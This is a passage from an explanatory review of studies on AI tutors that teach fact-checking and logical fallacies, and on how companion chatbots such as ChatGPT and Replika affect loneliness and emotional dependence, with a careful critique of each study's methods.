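For the month-long study, Rani and colleagues modelled their chatbot on the one that Costello and others had used to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It was meant to change minds about particular items, so the study didn't test AI-framed questioning, though the chatbot did ask some questions. The researchers used a language model to label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as guided questions, checking sources and looking for flaws in an image. They then examined which strategies were associated with better detection of fakes.

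Guided questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the chat (a correlation of −0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with higher accuracy afterwards, when people judged alone (0.29). This pattern would be expected if questions slow people down at first but also teach them something. Judging from the paper's counts, however, the comparison rests on only 48 cases, 40 with guided questions and eight without. The link with later accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and with so many strategies to test, chance alone could easily produce one result that strong.

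The direction of cause is also doubtful. Guided questions were most strongly linked (0.46) to accuracy *before* the chat. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned from questions over the month. Another explanation is that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task, perhaps because it had less to correct. Questions about people's confidence were linked to worse results when they worked alone afterwards (−0.42).

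Other researchers have built LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches people about logical fallacies. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it breaks a student's argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. For example, a student might argue that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals, which assumes that the friend's conduct reflects on the candidate. LFTutor asks for evidence if the student has given none, challenges the assumption if it is unclear, and rebuts the argument if it is complete but still flawed. It also explains the flaw if the student asks, so it combines questions with the direct help that people seemed to need in the fact-checking study.

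Ordinary chatbots don't seem to teach this way by default. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate lessons between a teacher and a student, 53% of the dialogues contained no explicit challenge to the student's reasoning. Twenty people who tried LFTutor rated it above ordinary chatbots, but their ratings aren't evidence that they learned more. In the month-long study, the group's unaided accuracy did not improve, though Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as having moved from scepticism about the AI to confidence in it. One of them said at the start that the AI had taught them nothing, and four weeks later that it had taught them how to identify true information.

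## How do human-like AI characters and chatbots affect the people who use them?

Using a human-like chatbot for a few minutes a day seems to make little difference to most people's loneliness after a few weeks. Heavy users tend to be worse off, but studies so far can't show that chatbots are the cause. Danry helped make the case for AI characters that would benefit people, and later co-wrote a paper on a trial, run by his MIT colleagues and OpenAI, of how a month of chatbot use affects people.

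### The hopeful case

An *AI-generated character* is a digital portrayal of a real or invented person whose face, voice or words come from a machine-learning model. For example, a talking portrait of Marie Curie might teach a physics class about radioactivity. In the Perspective article *AI-generated Characters for Supporting Personalized Learning and Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Danry and colleagues (2021) argued that such characters could be useful in education and health care. The article doesn't report an experiment.

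The team also released software for making the characters. According to MIT News, the software adds a visible, traceable watermark to each video so that viewers can distinguish it from real footage. One proposed use was to protect privacy in sensitive conversations by letting a patient speak through a generated face instead of showing their own.

A year later, Pataranutaporn, Leong and colleagues (2022), with Danry as one of three joint first authors, ran an experiment with 134 people who learned from a virtual instructor. *AI-Generated Virtual Instructors Based on Liked or Admired People Can Improve Motivation* reports that an instructor who resembles someone the learner likes or admires can improve motivation and foster positive emotions. But people can enjoy a lesson more without learning more from it, and the title includes no claim about learning.

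A character that people enjoy talking to could also keep a lonely person chatting when they might otherwise have called a friend. The trial with OpenAI tested for such harms.

### A month with ChatGPT

Cathy Mengying Fang and Auren Liu led the trial, and Danry was the paper's third author. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which made the model they tested. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days.

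They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three conversation types. Some participants could talk about anything, some had personal conversations (such as about a treasured memory) and the rest had non-personal ones (such as about the history of a technology). This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Questionnaires measured four *psychosocial outcomes*: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Emotional dependence* means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. *Problematic use* is excessive or compulsive use that harms a person's life.

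Participants chatted for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the month. Individual averages ranged from about one minute a day to about 28, so any evidence from the trial about heavy use comes from a minority of participants.

### Two versions of the result

In the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, released in March 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues reported that people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but somewhat less dependent. Much of the press coverage dates from that spring and describes these results.

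The paper's October 2025 revision no longer reports an advantage for voice. The new abstract, which the Media Lab publishes under the title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

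The difference comes from the analysis. The March models held daily usage constant, so they compared voice users with text users who chatted for the same length of time. The main models in the revision adjust only for starting scores, age and gender. Fang and colleagues also describe the differences for personal conversations as "not significant after correction", meaning after applying a stricter threshold to each result to account for the number they tested.

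Holding usage constant can undo the benefit of random assignment, because people decide how long to chat *after* they learn which chatbot they have. For example, voice might be so pleasant that quite sociable people use it for ten minutes a day, while only very lonely people use text that long. Among the ten-minute users, the voice group would then look less lonely, even if voice had no effect on loneliness. The same problem affects the finding that the advantage faded, since heavy users of voice may have differed from heavy users of text. The October analysis avoids this by comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned.

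The correction matters because the trial offers many chances for a fluke. Comparing each voice with text, and each set type of conversation with the open-ended type, makes four comparisons. With four outcomes, that is 16. If none of the conditions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be about 56%. (The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.)

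For both reasons, the October version is more reliable. With about 327 people in each mode, the researchers would probably have detected a moderate difference between the effects of voice and text, though this doesn't prove the effects are identical. People and the AI behaved differently across conditions, but those differences didn't lead to detectable changes in the four outcomes over a month of about five minutes' use a day.

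### Does heavy use do the harm?

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes appears in both versions. The researchers assigned the mode and the conversation type but let participants choose how long to chat beyond the minimum. The link may therefore mean that long conversations with a chatbot make people lonelier, or that loneliness led people to chat for longer.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of this problem. Starting loneliness was by far the strongest predictor of final loneliness (β = 0.877 in the March version).

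The adjustment can't remove the effects of events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot every evening and also been lonelier by the fourth week, and would appear in the analysis as a heavy user who got worse. A short questionnaire also measures loneliness imprecisely, so one of two people with the same starting score may actually have been lonelier, and that person may have chatted more.

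The revised abstract also reports that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, had higher emotional dependence and more problematic use. The study did not assign participants' levels of trust or attraction either, so depending on a chatbot may lead people to trust it.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a companion paper that Danry also co-wrote, looked at ordinary ChatGPT users. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as affectionate language or requests for support. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these cues. In a survey of 4,076 users, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. Very high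 usage was again associated with signs of dependence, but these people had also chosen how much to use ChatGPT, so even this larger sample can't show whether heavy use caused the dependence.

In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional cues were between three and ten times as common in voice as in text. People who want to talk about their feelings may prefer to speak, so this difference doesn't show that voice draws people into an emotional relationship with the machine. In the trial, which randomly assigned people a chatbot with or without a voice, the revised analysis found no significant difference in dependence.

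### Compared with what?

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and no reanalysis can make up for that. It can show how one kind of chatbot compares with another, but not whether chatbots help or harm people overall. In the March version, Fang and colleagues reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but the chatbots may not be the reason. Some people may have signed up at a low point and recovered as they would have anyway, and others may have liked having a small task every day.

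Even with such a group, the answer depends on what the other people do instead. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it isn't a fixed property of the chatbot. Half an hour with ChatGPT at midnight may be better than spending that time lying awake worrying, but worse than spending it on the phone to a sister. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they could give opposite answers for the same person and conversation.

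In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play text-based word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting had no significant overall effect on loneliness, on relationships or on *social health*, which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. With only about 90 people in each group, they could have missed a small benefit or harm. A large effect in either direction looks unlikely, at least for people who are paid to chat as part of a study.

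Guingrich and Graziano think the average obscures differences between participants. Those who said they wanted company or someone to talk to were more likely to *anthropomorphise* the chatbot, or attribute human qualities to it. For example, they agreed more with statements such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself". Participants who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had a greater impact on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. The researchers suggest that wanting connection leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which in turn lets it affect their dealings with other people. They write that this "may be cause for concern".

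The measure behind this concern does not separate harm from benefit. Participants rated the chatbot's influence on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant neither harmful nor helpful, and the researchers calculated how far each rating was from 4. Someone who answered 6 because Replika had made them more confident with friends would therefore get the same score as someone who answered 2 because it had caused arguments at home, so a "greater impact" could be entirely good. The researchers also kept a second score that preserved the direction. They did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as human-like, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. People who felt that the conversations were changing their lives may have begun to see the software as more human-like as a result.

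### A chatbot or a classmate

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a companion chatbot helps with loneliness as much as a person does. They studied 296 students in their first semester at university, a time when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student texted with a chatbot, texted with another student or kept a journal. The study was preregistered, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The news site 404 Media reports that only texting with a person had a significant effect on loneliness, even though the students hadn't chosen their partners.

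The chatbot had a reasonable chance to succeed. The researchers had designed it to be highly supportive, and it had a name, Sam, and talked to students on Discord, a messaging app where they might chat with friends. But Metko notes in her summary of the study that the human pairs first met in person, so the study didn't purely compare texting a person with texting a machine. Part of the benefit may have come from that meeting, or from knowing that they might run into each other on campus. This hardly matters to a student deciding what to do about loneliness, because the chance of an actual friendship is one of the advantages of texting a classmate. But a designer can't conclude from this study that there is something wrong with how Sam wrote its messages.

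A first-year student also has many potential friends nearby. In UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Dunn says that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. A housebound widower, for example, may have no classmates to text, and his realistic alternative to a chatbot may be watching television.

Some evidence suggests that very lonely people have more to gain. PsyPost describes a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students in China, in which those who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. Guingrich and Graziano didn't recruit people for being lonely, and participants who weren't lonely had little room to improve. The Chinese result still needs some caution. The students knew whether they had been talking to an app marketed as a "friend who always listens", and some may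 have reported feeling less lonely because they thought they were supposed to.

### A year of ordinary use

Researchers at least partly decided how these participants spent their time. Dunigan Folk and Dunn (2026) instead followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and asked how they used chatbots of their own accord. According to PsyPost, between 26% and 30% of them used chatbots for social purposes at any one time.

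Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. This is direct evidence that loneliness can come before heavy use, which could explain the link between the two in the OpenAI–MIT trial. But they also found that when people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore increase each other, which would make a short trial a poor guide to the effects of long use.

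The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* says that increased chatbot use "led to" increased isolation, but in their paper Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Isolation in September can't have caused chatbot use in May, but something else could have caused both. The researchers adjusted for several major events, including moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. Still, someone becoming depressed might turn to a chatbot in May and feel isolated by September, and might have felt just as isolated even without using one.

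The result also depends on the measure of loneliness. Chatbot use predicted more isolation on a single question about emotional isolation, but it didn't predict a significant fall in social connection, which the researchers measured with a broader and more stable set of questions. One explanation is that a person's sense of connection is deep-rooted and takes longer than four months to change. But answers to a single question also vary more from day to day. Because the pattern is exploratory and appears only in the noisier measure, other researchers should try to repeat it before anyone relies on it. An independent team would be best, since the survey and the experiment with first-year students come from the same laboratory.
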